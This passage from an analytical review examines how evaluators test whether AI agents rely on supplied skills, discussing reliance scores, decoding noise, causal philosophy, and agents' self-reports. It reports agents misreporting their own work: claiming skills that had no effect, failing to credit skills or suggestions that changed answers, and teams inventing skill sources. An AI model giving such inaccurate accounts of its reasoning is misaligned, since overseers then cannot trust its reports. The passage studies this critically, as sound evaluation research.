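| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+ third sample | +46.2 | −23.1 | 1 | 19 | 78 |
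| Llama-3.3-70B, Math500 | +14.2 | −39.4 | 3 | 42 | 99 |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 | +15.5 | 13 | 2 | 71 |
| Mistral Small 24B, MBPP+ third sample | −37.9 | −45.5 | 1 | 31 | 66 |

The unpaired figure can depend heavily on a few tasks, as the DeepSeek row shows. The model fetched a skill on 78 of the 80 tasks, so the +46.2 compares those 78 with the other two, both of which it got wrong.

These losses don't show that skills generally do harm. Many of the models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and Cho and Park switched off the models' built-in reasoning. The skills covered standard techniques, such as checking for empty inputs or factoring a polynomial, which the models may well have known already.

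It is also unclear whether the text of the skills caused the damage. Llama-3.3-70B scored 42.1 points lower on Math500 as a whole when it had the library. Assuming 240 tasks in all, the weighted-average formula implies that it lost about 44 points on the tasks for which it received no skill. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.8 points lower on Math500 even though it never received a skill there. For these models, having a search tool seems to have been enough to lower their scores, perhaps because they handled the tool badly. When Cho and Park replaced the skills with filler text for two other models, RAE stayed negative.

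### When the agent selects the tasks

RAE removes one form of selection bias but leaves another, because a task enters the calculation only if the agent searched during the run with the library. Cho and Park therefore warn that RAE is not an unbiased causal effect for a set of tasks fixed in advance, and that it doesn't measure a model's general ability to use skills. Two models may search on different tasks, so the one with the higher RAE isn't necessarily better at using skills.

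The bias can also affect a single model on a single kind of task. Suppose an agent has a library of skills that have no effect on its success. Half of its runs start badly and succeed 50% of the time, and the other half start well and succeed 90% of the time, so it solves 70% of tasks with or without the library. If it searches the library only after a bad start, it will pass 50% of the tasks on which it receives a skill. Half of the matched runs without the library will start well, so 70% of them will pass. RAE will be −20 points instead of zero.

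An evaluator could avoid this by letting the agent search in every run and withholding the skill in a random half of the runs where it searches. Both groups would then contain only runs in which the agent chose to search.

### From an average to a single run

If a pass rate rises from 34% to 50% with skills, the 16-point gain is a net result. Out of 100 tasks, the skills may have turned 16 failures into passes and caused no new failures. At the other extreme, all 34 tasks that passed without skills could fail with them, while 50 that failed now pass. The skills changed 16 results in the first case and 84 in the second.

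Average pass rates with and without skills set a minimum on how many successes depended on the skills. If 50 tasks pass with skills and only 34 pass without them, at least 16 of the 50 would have failed without the skills. By the same reasoning, the SkillsBench averages imply that at least about a third of the passing runs depended on the skills, and possibly all of them did. An auditor who has one passing run and knows only the averages can't tell whether that run depended on the skills.

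The minimum is much more informative for a task that agents almost never solve without help. On the flood task, where the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%, at least about 97% of the passing runs would have failed without the skill. An auditor could be fairly confident that any given passing run depended on having the skill available, without reading its trace. On a task that agents pass 70% of the time with or without the skill, the minimum is zero. The skill may have changed nothing, caused as many passes as failures, or changed how the agent worked without affecting whether it passed.

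## Removing the skill from a single task

Hu and colleagues built BACKTRACE, a method that uses runs without the skill to test whether single answers depend on it, and published results for twelve models in July 2026. The method faces two problems. Answers often change for reasons unrelated to the skill's content, and an agent can follow a skill without its answer changing.

### Problems, models and runs

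The main test has 300 logic problems about invented categories, with 60 at each of five proof depths from two to ten. In one problem, Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a lorpusoid, every lorpusoid is a shumpusling and every shumpusling is loud. The model has to say whether the statement "Alex is loud" is true. Half of the statements in the test are true. The made-up words keep models from answering from memory. Each problem also contains three chains of distracting rules that end in the opposite answer, and a model can stray into one by applying a linking rule backwards. A program checked every answer and proof.

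A second test uses 283 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, across five levels of difficulty. These problems are more natural than the logic problems, but they are not guaranteed to require the skill.

The twelve models are the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. All twelve took the logic test, and six also took the mathematics test. They are small models by the standards of 2026, so the rates below may not hold for the strongest models.

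The correct skill for logic is Forward Chaining, an instruction to apply rules only in the stated direction. For mathematics, it is Problem Decomposition. Neither skill contains the answer to any problem. Each model answers every problem under seven conditions: with no skill, with the correct skill, and with each of five variants. One variant is a complete skill for a different kind of task, and the others change the correct skill's wording, name or procedure.

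Hu and colleagues ran each condition only once. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, for the locally hosted models. For models accessed through a provider, they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where the provider allowed it and otherwise kept the default.

All six skill conditions are compared with the same no-skill run. This keeps the baseline constant, but any fluke in that run affects all six comparisons. If a model got a problem wrong in that run by chance but would usually solve it without a skill, every condition in which it answers correctly counts as a helpful flip.

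### Reliance and signed utility

Hu and colleagues give each problem two scores. Reliance is 1 if the model's answers with and without the skill differ. Signed utility is +1 if the skill changes a wrong answer to a right one, −1 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Before comparing the answers, a program puts them into a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same number count as the same answer. On the problem about Alex, Qwen2.5-14B answered "false" without a skill and "true", the correct answer, with one, so reliance is 1 and utility is +1. In mathematics, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which gives a reliance of 1 and a utility of 0.

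That can't happen on a true/false question, where every changed answer is either a helpful or a harmful flip. Over *N* such questions:

reliance rate = (helpful flips + harmful flips) / *N*

change in accuracy = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / *N*

The published figures fit these formulas only approximately, because Hu and colleagues count answers their program can't read as wrong when calculating accuracy but leave them out when calculating reliance. This makes little difference for most models, but for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the program could read only 78% to 87% of the logic answers, depending on the condition.

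Helpful and harmful flips can cancel out almost completely. When Qwen2.5-7B received a skill titled Forward Chaining that contained a different procedure, 42 answers changed from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell by about one percentage point, although 88 of its 300 answers changed. GPT-4.1-nano had 54 helpful and 63 harmful flips with the same altered skill.

However, the 88 changed answers don't show that Qwen2.5-7B used the skill. If a model is unsure of an answer, almost any change to its prompt may flip its answer, and such flips will also go in both directions.

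### How often an irrelevant skill changes the answer

We can check for this using the irrelevant skill, which on the logic problems was Problem Formalization, a complete skill whose procedure doesn't apply to them. If flips under Forward Chaining reflect use of its procedure, they should be much more common than flips under Problem Formalization. Hu and colleagues publish both rates in separate appendix tables but don't use them to test for noise, so the comparison below is a reinterpretation of their data.

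| Model | Accuracy, no skill | Reliance, correct skill | Reliance, irrelevant skill | Accuracy change, correct skill (points) | Accuracy change, irrelevant skill (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 29% | 44% | −5 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 29% | 31% | +17 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79% | 21% | 25% | 0 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 47% | 38% | 38% | −1 | +5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 68% | 33% | 35% | 0 | −10 |
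| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 71% | 20% | 17% | +3 | −3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 58% | 38% | 37% | 0 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94% | 9% | 11% | +2 | −2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86% | 19% | 19% | −1 | +1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 1% | 1% | −1 | −1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | 56% | 10% | +49 | +2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | 56% | 10% | +52 | 0 |

For ten of the twelve models, the correct skill changed answers less often than the irrelevant one, or at most 3 points more often. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer far more often with the irrelevant skill. In mathematics, none of the six models showed a clear gap, and the average reliance rate was 13% with either skill.

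Suppose an auditor learns that GPT-4.1-nano's answer to a logic problem changed when it received a skill, and has to guess which of the two skills it was. The model's answers change at nearly the same rate with either skill (38% and 37%), so the change is almost no help. For Qwen2.5-7B, a changed answer would point towards the irrelevant skill. A changed answer would be good evidence of Forward Chaining only for the two GPT-5.4 models, whose answers are more than five times as likely to change with that skill as with the irrelevant one.

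Unlike the other models, the GPT-5.4 models repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Without a skill, both scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4-nano answered "false" to 145 of the 150 true statements, which would make sense if the distracting rules had led it to the opposite conclusion, although Hu and colleagues point out that the answers alone don't prove this. The Forward Chaining skill includes a warning against the mistake that leads a model into those rules. With this skill, GPT-5.4-nano's rates imply about 157 helpful flips and 11 harmful ones.

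Some answers may have changed because the irrelevant skill's text distracted the model or otherwise influenced it, rather than by chance. To separate that influence from chance, Hu and colleagues would have had to repeat the no-skill run and count how often the answer changed with nothing added (the noise floor). Without this repeat, the comparison shows that most flips don't depend on having the right procedure, but it doesn't show what caused them.

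This also affects the paper's worked example of a skill that influences an answer without the model acknowledging it. In that example, the Problem Formalization skill changed the answer to the problem about Alex to "true". Qwen2.5-14B's rates under that skill imply about 48 helpful and 45 harmful flips, so the correction could easily be one of many roughly random changes.

### Equal flip rates can hide a real effect

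The correct skill can have an effect even when its reliance rate is similar to the irrelevant skill's. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answers about equally often with either skill, but its accuracy rose by 17 points with Forward Chaining, the correct skill, and by 1 point with Problem Formalization, the irrelevant one. The rates imply that with Forward Chaining, roughly 69 answers changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, while with Problem Formalization the two kinds of change were almost equally common.

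A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose a model answers a true/false question correctly with probability *p* without the skill and *q* with it, and that the two runs are independent. The answer changes if exactly one of them is correct:

probability of a flip = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

expected utility = *q* − *p*

If *p* is 0.5, the probability of a flip is 0.5 whatever the value of *q*. A useless skill (*q* = 0.5) and a perfect one (*q* = 1) both change half of the answers, but the useless skill causes equal numbers of helpful and harmful flips, while the perfect skill causes only helpful ones. Even if the skill has no effect, a model that is right 90% of the time will change its answer on 18% of questions.

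Real models are less random than this, because they answer some questions the same way every time. But the formulas show why chance inflates the reliance rate and leaves the average utility roughly correct. Hu and colleagues warn that models with near-chance accuracy may be especially sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so they use the balance of helpful and harmful flips to interpret the direction of an effect. They also acknowledge that they followed one decoding path per condition and didn't measure how much answers vary between identical runs. Their confidence intervals don't include this variation, because they come from resampling the problems.

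The correct skill can also help by preventing mistakes that added text would cause. The irrelevant skill lowered the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy by 10 points, while Forward Chaining left it unchanged. Forward Chaining therefore seems to have no effect when compared with the no-skill run, but to improve accuracy by 10 points when compared with the irrelevant skill. Some of that gap may come from answers that the program couldn't read.

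### Why identical runs can differ

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, though in theory it shouldn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change a sum, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the system processes together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which "know" was the most probable next word in one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and "have" was the most probable in another, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the reasoning can differ too.

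They ran four models on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and 1.04 points on MATH-500. In a 32-bit format, these fell to 0 and 0.12. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from one 16-bit type to another on the same hardware, and the output text diverged on 49% to 100% of prompts, though different text can still end in the same answer.

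BACKTRACE's local runs used bfloat16 and included the DeepSeek model that Yuan and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues used the same serving system within each comparison, which should remove some of this variation, though they accept that some may remain.

A perfectly repeatable system wouldn't solve the problem. Adding any skill changes the prompt, which shifts the probability of every word that follows. If two words are nearly tied, an irrelevant sentence may reverse their ranking. The answer would then change in the same way each time the evaluator repeated the comparison, even though the skill's procedure had nothing to do with it.

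### An independent test with repeated runs

Another experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond artificial logic tasks. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested nine model configurations with skills written by a language model on 56 tasks, such as cleaning data and writing database queries. As a control, it included a skill about setting up office supplies that had the same layout as the real skill and was within 1% of its length. Each configuration attempted each task three times per condition, and the majority result counted.

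Out of 504 combinations of task and model, 19 changed from fail to pass and 23 from pass to fail when the agents were given the real skills instead of no skill. With the control, an office-supplies skill, 14 changed from fail to pass and 21 from pass to fail. The pass rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with the real skills than with the control (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +3.4). The real skills may have been poor, since the experiment included no expert-written ones. But an evaluator who saw only the 42 changed results could have mistaken them for evidence that the agents used the skills.

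The repeats also show chance variation directly. In 6.6% of the 2,520 combinations of task, model and condition in the main experiment, some attempts passed and others failed.

Even so, a single changed result can be convincing if the output contains something specific to the skill. One task asked the model to replace missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". One version of the skill advised copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. The output followed that advice and failed, but passed with a version of the skill that omitted it. The model would rarely make the skill's particular mistake by chance, whereas a change from "false" to "true" contains nothing specific to the skill.

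### When deleting the skill changes nothing

The opposite case raises a different objection. If the answer stays the same without the skill, the agent may still have used it. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent uses a skill if it follows the skill's instructions because it has read them, and reaches its answer by doing so.
2. An agent may have another method that gives the same answer, and may fall back on it when the skill is missing.
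3. In that case, deleting the skill leaves the answer unchanged, so reliance is 0.

A reliance of 0 therefore doesn't show that the agent didn't use the skill. The invoice-tax run that ends in €72.00 is an example.

The third premise follows from the definition of reliance, at least if chance doesn't interfere. The second is plausible for many tasks. In a control by Hu and colleagues, eight of the twelve models solved all 200 easy logic problems both with and without Forward Chaining. In the data-science experiment, models without skills already passed 97.6% of reporting tasks and 88.9% of database tasks, and the skill content appeared mostly redundant for these tasks.

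The first premise is the contentious one, because someone could insist that a skill plays no part in producing an answer if it makes no difference to that answer. Philosophers have debated the same question about causes in general. David Lewis's 1973 theory starts from the idea that an effect depends on a cause if the effect wouldn't have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis considered such dependence enough for causation but not necessary. In a standard example of what philosophers call preemption, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, who would otherwise have shot him, sees this and holds fire. The first assassin's shot clearly caused the dictator's death, even though he would have died without it.

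An agent that follows invoice-tax instead of its usual method is a similar case. The skill's method produces the total, while the usual method corresponds to the second assassin and is never used. The first premise is therefore reasonable when the skill replaces a method the agent would otherwise have used.

This test is harder to apply when the skill recommends what the agent would have done anyway. The instructions and the agent's training might then each be enough to produce the same step, like two rocks that hit a bottle together. This is called overdetermination, and Lewis thought people's judgements about such cases were too unclear to test a theory.

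The skill may also have done nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into a cup of coffee, unaware that the would-be killer never poisoned it. The intended victim survives, but not because of the antidote. Forward Chaining's ban on backward steps may likewise have no effect on a model that wouldn't have taken one. Deleting the skill gives a reliance of 0 both in this case and in the invoice case, so an evaluator can't conclude from that result either that the agent used the skill or that it didn't.

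### Looking for hidden dependence

One response in the philosophical literature is to hold the backup fixed and then remove the suspected cause. Let *S* be 1 if the skill is present, *F* be 1 if the agent follows it, *D* be 1 if the agent uses its default method and *C* be 1 if it gets €72.00. Suppose the agent always follows the skill when it has it:

*F* = *S*

*D* = 1 − *F*

*C* = max(*F*, *D*)

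With the skill, *F* = 1, *D* = 0 and *C* = 1. Deleting the skill sets *F* to 0, which switches on the default method (*D* = 1), so *C* is still 1. But if we hold *D* at 0 and change *S* to 0, *C* becomes 0, so on this account the skill was a cause of the total.

An evaluator usually can't switch off a habit the model learned in training, but can choose a task on which the habit gives a different answer from the skill, such as the invoice with three lines of €10.02. If repeated runs consistently give the house rule's total with the skill and the default method's total without it, the agent follows the house rule on that invoice. To extend this conclusion to the €72.00 invoice, the evaluator must assume the agent works the same way on both.

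Lewis's later theory suggests altering the cause instead of removing it. If the firm changes the tax rate in the skill from 20% to 25% and the total rises from €72.00 to €75.00, the agent is taking the rate from the skill, even if it would have assumed 20% without the skill.

Overdetermination between two skills is easier to test, because an evaluator can delete both. Suppose the firm also has a general accounting skill with the same rounding rule. On the €10.02 invoice, the agent gets €36.06 if either skill is present and €36.07 if neither is. A maintainer who deletes one skill at a time will find a reliance of 0 for each and may retire both, which would change the total to €36.07. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same problem in research on the internal parts of neural networks, where removing one part at a time systematically misses parts that can substitute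 for each other. Testing every combination of deletions would avoid this, but with many skills there are too many combinations to test.

Mueller also cautions against overstating the problem, because several causes of the same effect usually add up, and each then makes a measurable difference. Researchers have found preemption inside language models, where one part takes over after another is disabled, but when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination there. His argument is about a model's internal parts, so it applies to skills only by analogy. If skills behave the same way, many that look redundant in one pair of runs will still make an answer more likely.

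For example, a skill might raise the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 99%. Most pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without, would show no change, but enough repeated runs would reveal the difference. Lewis's account of chancy causes suits this case better than a single comparison does, because it defines a cause as something without which the effect would have been much less likely. A rise from 10% to 90% would clearly meet that standard, but it is debatable whether a rise from 90% to 99% would.

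### How far "conservative" answers the objection

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the redundancy objection. They accept that when the answer doesn't change, the model may still have used a similar procedure learned in training. They also call their measure conservative, because a skill may alter a model's internal computation without changing the answer. They claim only to measure whether the answer is sensitive to the supplied skill under fixed conditions.

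This is a good defence of the measure, because a maintainer who wants to know whether deleting a skill would change an answer doesn't need to know how the agent reached it. But reliance is "conservative" only in that it misses some use because of redundancy. It also counts answers that flipped by chance or merely because more text was present. This second error could be large for the ten models whose answers changed about as often with an irrelevant skill.

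The defence also doesn't apply to the stronger language elsewhere in the paper. Hu and colleagues say agents confidently cite "inert" skills, and they count it as an attribution failure when an agent claims to have used a skill whose removal leaves the answer unchanged. In the control with easy problems, eight models answered every problem correctly in both conditions, so they had no flips. Every claim of use by these models therefore counted as a failure, even if the model had followed Forward Chaining step by step. In that case, the claim would be false only if "used" means that the answer would have been different without the skill.

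## Asking the agent which skill it used

An evaluator can also ask the agent which skill it used. This takes one extra message, whereas a no-skill run takes a second attempt at the whole task. Hu and colleagues asked this in every BACKTRACE run, so their data show how well the agents' claims matched the effect of removing the skill.

### How BACKTRACE asks

The agent first writes its reasoning and final answer, and a program stores both. The agent then receives a separate message with a list of the skills available in that run and instructions to sort them into used and unused. It must not solve the problem again or revise its answer. The program accepts only names from the list, and the agent gets one chance to fix a badly formatted reply.

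Asking the agent after it has answered keeps the question from influencing the answer, but the agent can then read its own reasoning and may pick the skill that seems to fit, as an outside reader would.

### Four combinations and three scores

Each run either has a changed answer or doesn't, compared with the no-skill run, and the agent either claims the skill or doesn't. Here are the four combinations, with invented counts for 100 runs:

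| | Agent claims the skill | Agent does not claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer differs from the no-skill run | faithful explicit use: 24 | silent uptake: 6 |
| Answer is the same | performative use: 36 | correct rejection: 34 |

Hu and colleagues calculate three scores from these counts. The silent-uptake rate is the share of changed answers for which the agent did not claim the skill:

6 / (6 + 24) = 20%

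The performative-use rate is the share of claims made when the answer had not changed:

36 / (36 + 24) = 60%

The Attribution Fidelity Score combines the two kinds of error and runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

(2 × 24) / (2 × 24 + 6 + 36) = 0.53

It is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, here 80% and 40%. None of the formulas include the 34 correct rejections, so all three scores would stay the same if the agent correctly rejected a skill in another thousand runs.

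An agent counts as "performative" if it claims to have used a skill and its answer is unchanged, although the word suggests that the agent is putting on a show. An agent that followed invoice-tax and got €72.00 would therefore count as performative if it said it had used the skill.

### Relevant and irrelevant skills

On the logic problems, the twelve models claimed to have used the correct skill, Forward Chaining, in 97% to 100% of runs, but their reliance on it ranged from 1% to 56%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini both claimed the skill every time, although removing it changed about 1% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 56% of GPT-5.4-mini's. The mathematics results were similar, with claims in 87% to 100% of runs and reliance between 7% and 20%.

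If agents claimed every skill they received, they would claim irrelevant ones just as often. Some models did, but others almost never claimed them:

| Model (logic problems) | Claims, correct skill | Performative-use rate, correct skill | Fidelity score, correct skill | Claims, irrelevant skill | Silent-uptake rate, irrelevant skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 71% | 0.45 | 69% | 32% |
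| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 71% | 0.45 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 79% | 0.35 | 23% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 98% | 62% | 0.54 | 68% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 99% | 67% | 0.50 | 19% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 100% | 80% | 0.33 | 89% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 62% | 0.55 | 96% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 92% | 0.15 | 9% | 97% |
| GPT-5-nano | 97% | 82% | 0.30 | 23% | 78% |
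| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 100% | 44% | 0.72 | 95% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 44% | 0.72 | 100% | 0% |

A claim from GPT-5.4-mini that it used a skill therefore doesn't show whether the skill suited the task. Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, always claimed to have used the correct skill and never claimed to have used the irrelevant one. It may have been reporting which procedure matched its reasoning. That is a sensible reading of "used", and it doesn't require predicting what the model would have answered without the skill.

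Qwen2.5-14B nevertheless has a silent-uptake rate of 100% for the irrelevant skill. In one of these runs, Hu and colleagues' worked example about Alex, the irrelevant Problem Formalization skill changed the model's answer from "false" to "true". When asked afterwards, the model listed no skills as used and Problem Formalization as unused, so the run counts as silent uptake. Hu and colleagues say only that the answer was sensitive to the added text, not that the model carried out the skill's procedure.

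The model's denial may well be right, because its changes under this skill look largely random. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, also warns that paired runs can differ even when the skill has no effect. Some recorded silent uptake is therefore probably noise, and an agent can't be expected to credit a skill for changes the skill didn't cause.

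### A score that rises with unstable answers

When an agent claims the skill in every run, the fidelity score depends only on the reliance rate. Let *R* be that rate and *N* the number of runs. The agent then has *RN* cases of faithful explicit use, (1 − *R*)*N* cases of performative use and no silent uptake, so

fidelity score = 2*RN* / (2*RN* + (1 − *R*)*N*) = 2*R* / (1 + *R*)

The formula gives 0.72 for GPT-5.4-mini, where *R* is 0.56, and 0.45 for Qwen2.5-14B, where *R* is 0.29. Both match the published scores. With the correct skill, nearly all the models are at or close to this limit, so the differences in their fidelity scores come from how often their answers changed, not from anything they said.

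This produces some odd rankings. GPT-4.1-nano scores 0.55 and GPT-5-mini 0.01, although both claimed the skill almost every time. GPT-4.1-nano's answers changed about as often with the irrelevant skill as with the relevant one, so much of its score may come from unstable answers. GPT-5-mini solved nearly every problem with or without help, so its answers almost never changed to match its claims.

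Hu and colleagues derive the same formula and accept that in this limit the score adds no second causal signal. They point out that silent uptake was above zero in 58 of their 108 combinations of model, skill condition and subject, so the limit doesn't apply to the whole evaluation. But it applies to most of the results for the correct skill, and the finding that agents claim skills regardless of their effect is based on those results.

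Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. It averages how often the agent claims the skill when the answer changed and how often it doesn't claim the skill when the answer stayed the same. The invented counts give (24/30 + 34/70) / 2, or 0.64. An agent that always or never claims the skill gets 0.50, whatever its reliance rate.

### Two controls

Hu and colleagues also asked for the answer and the attribution in a single reply, to check whether asking about the skill separately had caused the high claim rates. The models still claimed the correct skill in 98% to 100% of runs. Their performative-use rates differed from those in the main test by a median of less than 2 points and a maximum of 10. Asking separately therefore doesn't explain the high claim rates, although asking about a named skill at all may still encourage a claim.

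The other control used 200 short logic problems without the distracting rules to test whether models made false claims only because the main problems confused them. The eight models that solved every problem with and without Forward Chaining all had a performative-use rate of 100%.

That figure doesn't measure how often the agent claims the skill. If no answers change, it will be 100% whether the agent claims the skill in all 200 runs or in just one. It also can't distinguish false claims from true ones made when the agent followed the skill but didn't need it.

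One comparison suggests that some of these claims were true. GPT-5-mini reported using the skill in every run of the main test, where removing it changed about 1% of answers. When Hu and colleagues altered the skill to permit backward steps, the model again reported using it every time, but 19% of its answers differed from the no-skill run and its accuracy fell from 100% to 81%. The model was evidently using at least part of the altered text. It may have followed the correct version too, even though it gave almost the same answers without it.

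Research on citations has found the same problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that uses what it learned in training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that says so. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but the model didn't get the answer from the document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for such citations by copying four words of a model's answer into another passage and asking again. In one variant, a standard 7-billion-parameter model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. This isn't evidence of widespread false citation, because they had chosen passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, and it cited them 100% of the time without the added words. The high rate came from how they selected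 the passages, much as the 100% performative-use rate comes from selecting models whose answers never changed. The added words had a real but much smaller effect when the test used passages the model hadn't cited before, so that the rate without those words was zero. The model then moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets.

### Frontier models and repeated runs

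A later experiment used stronger models and a better baseline, though it tested users' suggestions instead of skills. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions with a suggested answer, such as a user's remark that the answer might be X. The models had to end each reply with a line naming any information their answer depended on, or "none".

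Zhou and colleagues tested whether a suggestion mattered by running each question four more times without it. If the model hadn't followed the suggestion, they classed it as non-influential. If the model had given the suggested answer, they classed the suggestion as influential when at most one of the four extra runs gave that answer, and as non-influential when three or four did. They left out cases where two did.

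Repeating the no-skill run reduces the noise in such a test but doesn't remove it. If a model gets a true/false question right 90% of the time with or without a skill, a similar rule with four no-skill runs would still make the skill look influential about 10% of the time, compared with 18% for a single pair of runs. This happens mostly because the one run with the skill goes wrong by chance, so an evaluator needs to repeat that run too.

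Most of the frontier models had the opposite fault to the models in BACKTRACE. Nine of the eleven credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 10% and GPT-6.1-sol at 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones, so its claims carried little information. Balanced accuracy across the eleven ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

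The difference probably depends more on what the models were asked about than on which models were tested. GPT-5-nano claimed the correct skill in 97% of BACKTRACE runs but credited only 20% of the suggestions that influenced it. An agent is supposed to follow a skill, and in BACKTRACE it is asked about the skill by name, whereas a careful model perhaps shouldn't rely on a user's guess and has to mention it unprompted. A model can also treat the same answer differently depending on where it appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of influential suggestions from users, but 92% of influential answer keys placed in its system prompt (the standing instructions above the conversation).

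The word "used" is ambiguous, so Zhou and colleagues tried a clearer question with two open models, asking them to name information only if the answer would change without it. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 0.80 to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B. At least for these models, the ambiguity of the question wasn't the main problem.

Training worked better. Zhou and colleagues took a model's own replies, rewrote only the final attribution line to match the result of the removal test, and trained the model on them. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 in four open models. But training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at crediting the output of tools, where its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. They didn't test skills, so a model trained this way may not report skills any more accurately. Their labels also have the same limitation as reliance, because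 "non-influential" means only that the answer didn't change. The model may still have used the information.

### Teams of agents

It is harder to tell which skill contributed to a result in a team of agents, because an agent may act on a message without knowing which skill shaped it. *MASkills* (2026) describes a system that improves a team's skills by having a language model judge whether each skill helped, was redundant or caused a failure. If that judgement is wrong, the system may rewrite a skill that was working and leave the faulty one alone.

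Hu and colleagues tested teams on 150 of the logic problems and 142 of the mathematics problems. A logic team has three specialists, for facts, rules and verification, and an aggregator that gives the final answer. One specialist receives the skill, and all the agents exchange ordinary messages. In the comparison run, the same team works without the skill. After answering, the team has to name the most influential agent, the skills used and the agent that supplied each skill.

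Removing the skill from its holder changed the team's answer on 1% to 39% of logic problems, depending on the model. Hu and colleagues call this propagation. If the team's answer changes and the team fails to name both the skill and its holder, they call it "skill laundering", a lost source in plainer terms. This happened on 0% to 39% of all logic problems. Seven of the twelve teams illustrate the range:

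| Model (logic teams) | Answer changed | Answer changed and source lost | Skill and holder both named | Skill or source named when the team had no skill | Credited teammate differs from the one whose removal mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33% | 33% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 20% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 28% | 28% | 0% | 59% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 35% | 33% | 4% | 95% | 3% |
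| GPT-4.1-nano | 30% | 29% | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 0% | 71% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 13% | 30% | 100% | 69% |

In most teams, nearly every changed answer came with a lost source. The mathematics teams did no better. Their answers changed on 9% to 17% of problems, and the source was lost on almost all of those. Some of the changed answers will be due to chance, since each agent in a team can add random variation and Hu and colleagues don't report repeating the team runs.

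GPT-5-mini's logic team had the reverse problem. It correctly named the skill and its holder on 71% of problems, although removing the skill changed about 1% of its answers. Naming the skill and its holder correctly therefore doesn't show that the skill affected the answer. On mathematics, the same model named both correctly only 1% of the time.

Teams without any skill still named a skill or a source on 59% to 100% of logic problems and 77% to 100% of mathematics problems. Taken at face value, these results suggest that teams make up a skill or source about as readily as they fail to credit a real one.

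### Which teammate mattered

The last column of the table compares the teammate that the team called most influential with the one whose removal changed the most answers. The two differed in 2% to 99% of reports across the twelve models.

This comparison is rough. Hu and colleagues choose one top contributor for the whole set of problems, so a team can be marked wrong for correctly crediting the verifier on a problem where the verifier mattered most. If two specialists tie, they use a fixed order to choose between them. When removing any specialist rarely changes the answer, a handful of problems could determine the top contributor.

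Removing an agent takes away its contribution, but it also changes what every teammate that reads its messages receives. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that the result reflects the value of the agent's presence, not of the particular message it sent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that keeping or removing agents doesn't fully define who contributed, since agents reuse and transform one another's work. So a team that credits the "wrong" teammate may be answering a different but reasonable question.

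### Does strict name matching inflate the failures?

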